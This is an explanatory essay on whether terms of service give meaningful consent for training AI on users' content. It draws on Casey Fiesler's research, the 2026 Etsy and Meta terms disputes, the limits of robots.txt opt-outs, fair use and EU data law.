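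## Why permission in the terms may not be meaningful consent

Reddit's licence probably gave the company the legal right to sell access to its users' posts. But consent is meaningful only if people know what they are agreeing to and have a real chance to refuse. Fiesler has long argued that a website's terms are a poor guide to whether a use of people's content is ethical, though she developed the argument for academic researchers rather than AI companies.

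### "Data is people"

In *Data is People* (2020), a talk on research ethics, Fiesler discussed two questions researchers ask before collecting online data: whether the terms of service prohibit it, and whether the data is public. The abstract of a 2022 keynote, also called *Data Is People*, describes such tests as "all wrong". As in her study of scraping rules, she wanted researchers to consider the context, including who is collecting the data and what users expect.

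One of Fiesler's slides shows a plea from a 19-year-old with HIV who can't afford healthy food. Another cites a study of medical papers that used Twitter data, which found that 72% of the papers quoted at least one tweet and that the quotations could be traced to a user 84% of the time. Someone who publicly asks followers for help has not clearly agreed to be quoted in a medical journal.

For *This Isn't Your Data, Friend*, Klassen and Fiesler interviewed people who engage with Black Twitter, an informal network of Black users of the site. Participants' feelings about research depended on the type of content and on the researcher's background and relationship to the community. Many advised researchers to get to know the community first and to work openly. But a content licence usually grants the same permission for every post, regardless of type, and if it is sublicensable, the company chooses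 who else receives the content.

Fiesler discussed AI training in a 2025 keynote, *Scraping the Surface*. Its abstract raises the question of whether training data "should have been used in the first place" and links it to the older debate about research. The abstract mentions consent, privacy and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, but not terms of service.

Applying Fiesler's criticism of terms of service to AI training means combining different parts of her work. The resulting argument has three premises: people do not know what they accepted, they could not have foreseen AI training when they posted, and many cannot refuse without losing a service or community they depend on.

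### Agreeing without knowing

The first premise has the best evidence, since few people read terms and most of Fiesler's survey participants were wrong about sublicensing. Recent work on AI companies' contracts starts from the same assumption. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit and Blankvoort, 2026) examined six generative AI services and found that providers could use people's inputs for a wide variety of purposes. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) warns that terms few people read can eliminate whole categories of legal claim. Neither study measured how well users understood the contracts.

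Contract law, however, is based on outward agreement. In *Let's Not All Read Terms of Service*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell explains that American courts require both sides to show they agree by some action, such as clicking a button. Mitchell also points out that people rarely read their leases or mortgages in full. Nobody could rely on a contract if the other side could escape it by saying they hadn't read it.

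A rule for deciding which agreements to enforce doesn't show what people knowingly chose. Someone who signs a mortgage without reading it still knows that they are borrowing money to buy a house. Similarly, people who join a photography site know that it will display their pictures, but they may not know that it can pass them to an AI developer. Clicking "I agree" is therefore much better evidence of consent to the basic exchange than to the rest of the contract.

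Mitchell does not think following the crowd is always safe either. He describes Black home buyers in 1950 who expected an ordinary mortgage but received a contract designed to take the house and all their payments after one late cheque.

### Uses that nobody had in mind

The photographer who uploaded a picture in 2015 had little reason to think about image generators. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) uses a similar case to illustrate consent assemblies, in which a group of users and non-users would hear evidence and decide whether a company may reuse data. The imagined assembly refuses to allow training on old uploads because users did not anticipate the technology when they consented. The outcome is hypothetical, so it illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence of what a real group would decide.

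People can consent to uses they can't predict. A photographer who deliberately releases a picture for any purpose has accepted that some uses will be surprising. But this consent requires knowing that the permission is open-ended, so the argument again depends on its first premise.

Changes in devices and formats justify flexible terms about the technology a company uses to host content, but not about the purposes it uses that content for, even if the company argues that hosting requires broad wording. Adobe's licence, for instance, combines broad wording with a limited purpose.

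The second premise also weakens over time. Anyone who reads Reddit's current agreement will see that it mentions AI training, and many people who have never read it now know that companies train models on posts. But they may still not know about a particular deal. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, includes a complaint from a user who had only just learned that an AI company had been training on their posts for two years under a partnership.

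### The cost of refusing

A recent case at Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how much users can lose by refusing new terms. On 26 October 2026, Etsy published terms that explicitly let the company and its partners train AI on sellers' content from 16 December. Aaron Millard, a Canadian greeting card artist, deleted his shop after eight years and 11,200 sales. He told Sataua (2026), in *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out*, that leaving just before the holidays was "a frightening leap to take". Cognitive Surplus, a small stationery company, closed its shop after 13 years and 67,000 sales.

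These sellers could refuse, and some moved to their own websites or to a competitor. But Etsy has about 5.8 million active sellers, and nobody outside the company knows how many left, according to Thesis9's *Can Etsy Sellers Opt Out of AI Training?* (2026). A seller who stays through December may be staying because they need the income. Closing a shop also doesn't withdraw the licence for content already uploaded.

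Some people would lose a community if they left a site. Fiesler's 2020 slides quote a participant in her research with Brianna Dym on online fan communities, who said that some members "can only be who they are online" because their families might throw them out. The participant was describing the danger of exposure, but the remark also explains why some people can't easily leave a site.

Mitchell answers that websites do not have to offer their services, so users may leave but "aren't entitled to take the service and leave the terms". This argument is most persuasive for terms that a service needs, but Zoom and Adobe kept operating after they gave up the disputed permissions. Reddit has a better case because licensing income helps support a free site, but it could explain that trade to users and let them choose between allowing training and, say, paying for a subscription.

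Mitchell also argues that negotiating with every visitor would cost far more than running a simple website. That is true of negotiating a whole contract, but asking a single question about AI training would cost much less. Adobe could have added that question to its pop-up. A company can't easily ask people who have abandoned their accounts, but it could leave their content out of the training data.

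The more serious problem for companies may be that many users would refuse if asked. In a survey by Sinha and Li, described in Hingle's *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (2026), 44% of respondents said they would never accept the bulk sale of their content, and another 40% would consider it only for payment.

### Why few people opt out

With an opt-out, the company doesn't have to wait for answers, and people who object can still refuse, but only if they know about the setting and can use it.

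*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Savage and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and examined the tools for keeping AI crawlers off their websites. The main tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. According to Hingle's account, 75% of the artists wanted to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Among those who had, the most common obstacle was not knowing how to use it.

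The researchers also examined eight services that artists use to build or host websites. Four gave users no way to change robots.txt, and only one of the other four, Carbonmade, blocked AI crawlers by default. Customers on Wix's paid plan could edit the file, but no one in the sample of 1,100 artist sites had done so. Squarespace had a simple switch for blocking AI crawlers, but only 17% of its users in the sample had turned it on.

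The 75% figure comes from a survey and the 17% figure from a sample of websites, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how many people failed to act on their wishes. The survey participants were mostly North American illustrators, recruited through Discord and professional networks, and may have been unusually worried about AI. Some Squarespace users may have seen the switch and decided they didn't mind. Still, so few people used even this simple switch that a company can't reasonably treat an unchanged setting as approval.

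Opting out also may not work. Robots.txt is only a request, and Liu and colleagues found that it had limited effect on crawlers that ignore it. An artist's settings don't apply to copies of a picture posted on social media. Some opt-outs are difficult by design, or at least seem so to users. Another complaint in *Move Fast and Mend Things* describes a platform that asked for screenshots proving that its AI models had the user's personal information.

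### What protest changed at Etsy and Meta

Etsy's sellers had no setting to control AI training, so they complained publicly. By 20 November, Etsy had promised The New York Times that it would revise the terms (*Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site's new AI policy*, 2026). It published the new version three days later. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, acknowledged that Etsy should have given sellers more context.

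Etsy's revised clause lists purposes for AI training, such as improving search, advertising items and detecting fraud. Etsy also promises not to train models "designed to replace your creativity" or to make copycat versions of sellers' items. But Morton (2026) points out in *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash* that the part about Etsy's partners describes the company's intentions and does not expressly bind the partners.

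Etsy kept the permission to train and the perpetual, irrevocable licence, and removed an explicit reference to opt-out rights. Sellers gained a promise about the use many feared most, but still had no dedicated way to refuse other uses. Morton notes that Etsy prohibits other companies from training AI on its marketplace information without permission.

Under terms due to take effect on 30 October 2026, Meta could have crawled websites associated with business accounts and used their content to train its products, among other purposes. News organisations feared that Meta would use their articles to build competing AI services. Meta said it wanted accurate product information for advertisements and recommendations, and was not trying to scrape news sites.

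In mid-October, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products. Legal experts thought the new wording still allowed broad scraping, according to a Nieman Lab report quoted in Heer's *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (2026). *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez and Deck, 2026) reports that Meta postponed the terms until 20 November and then delayed them indefinitely.

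By then, a Norwegian court had temporarily suspended the terms on 28 October at the request of 180 media companies, and the UK's competition regulator had announced an investigation on 30 October. Ortutay and Ciobanu (2026) add in *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* that Meta can already train AI on the public posts of ordinary Facebook and Instagram users, which the delay did not change.

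In both cases, protest partly substituted for consent by publicizing the terms before they took effect and putting pressure on the companies to change them. But each company still decided what to offer, and the result applied equally to people who objected, approved or had never heard of the dispute. The publishers also had lawyers and a trade association, which most users do not.

### If copyright law requires no permission

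Businesses apparently had to delete their accounts to opt out of Meta's terms. In *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, Heer (2026) suggested that the terms might protect Meta if a fair use defence failed. Fair use is the US copyright rule that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission.

In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that training AI on copyrighted books was fair use, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since rejected that defence in another AI training case. Fair use depends on the facts of each case, so neither ruling settles whether a company may train AI on social media posts.

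If fair use permits AI training, a developer might not need the content licence, and better terms would do little to stop scraping. This is a serious objection to relying on terms as a remedy, but it doesn't make them meaningful consent, because a company that relies on fair use is arguing that it didn't need the user's agreement. Fair use is also a defence only to copyright claims. It doesn't settle whether the company violated someone's privacy, and it probably wouldn't excuse Adobe from its contractual promise about generative AI.

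### Legal limits

American consumer protection law offers users limited help. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 warning concerned companies that change their terms quietly, but Etsy published its AI clause seven weeks before it was due to take effect. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that overreach, especially when companies try to force disputes into private arbitration, but users can't rely on this.

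European data protection law defines consent more strictly, requiring it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A general licence buried in the terms would not easily meet that standard. However, companies can sometimes rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of consent, in which case people have a right to object after learning about the use.

Thesis9 explains that this right could help Etsy sellers in the UK and the European Economic Area, but it applies to personal data rather than creative work as such, so it might cover a seller's portrait but not a greeting card design. An objection doesn't guarantee that the company will stop, though UK sellers can complain to the data protection regulator.

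EU copyright law lets creators opt their work out of commercial AI training. Hingle cites research arguing that this option mainly benefits large companies with the legal and technical resources to use it. Opting out may also offer little protection to someone who has already granted permission through a platform's terms.

### Distrust and Fiesler's remedies

Fiesler's February 2026 article on TikTok considers what happens when people look at the terms but misunderstand them. The old list of sensitive information that alarmed users referred to details that people disclose themselves, such as in videos or surveys. Fiesler presumed that TikTok included it to comply with state privacy laws. Meta's policy had a similar list.

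The passage on precise location was new, but major social media apps commonly collected this data, and TikTok's European policy already had similar wording. Users would have to grant permission through their phones. TikTok had not yet asked Americans to do so, but the new policy allowed the company to ask later.

Fiesler nevertheless thought people had reason to be cautious. Many worried about the new owners' ties to President Donald Trump, particularly those of Oracle, whose leader, Larry Ellison, supports him. Technical problems in the first week added to fears of censorship, though TikTok later blamed the problems on a power failure at a data centre. Uninstalls rose by 130% in the days after the change. Fiesler wrote that distrusting technology companies "isn't exactly irrational", but that confusing real risks with unfamiliar legal language can hide what is changing.

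The article does not discuss AI training, but it is relevant to consent because it describes how users can misread a clause and still have good reason to distrust the company behind it. Their anger is not evidence that the company has done anything new, but users who misunderstand the terms they accept have not given informed consent.

Fiesler proposes clearer policies and better explanations of data sharing, which would do more to inform people than to help them refuse. Mitchell wants websites to adopt standard terms under a recognisable brand, so that people could rely on the label without reading the contract, but users who disliked the terms would still need another site to use.

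Fiesler's most demanding recommendation, from a list of principles at the end of her 2020 talk, is that ethical consideration "comes first, not last". She was speaking about technology and data science generally, but for AI training, this would mean asking people before using their content. In the same talk, she used the term "ethical debt" for the consequences of ignoring possible harms at first and assuming that they can be fixed later. AI training fits that description well, because a company can change its terms after a protest much more easily than it can remove someone's work from a trained model.
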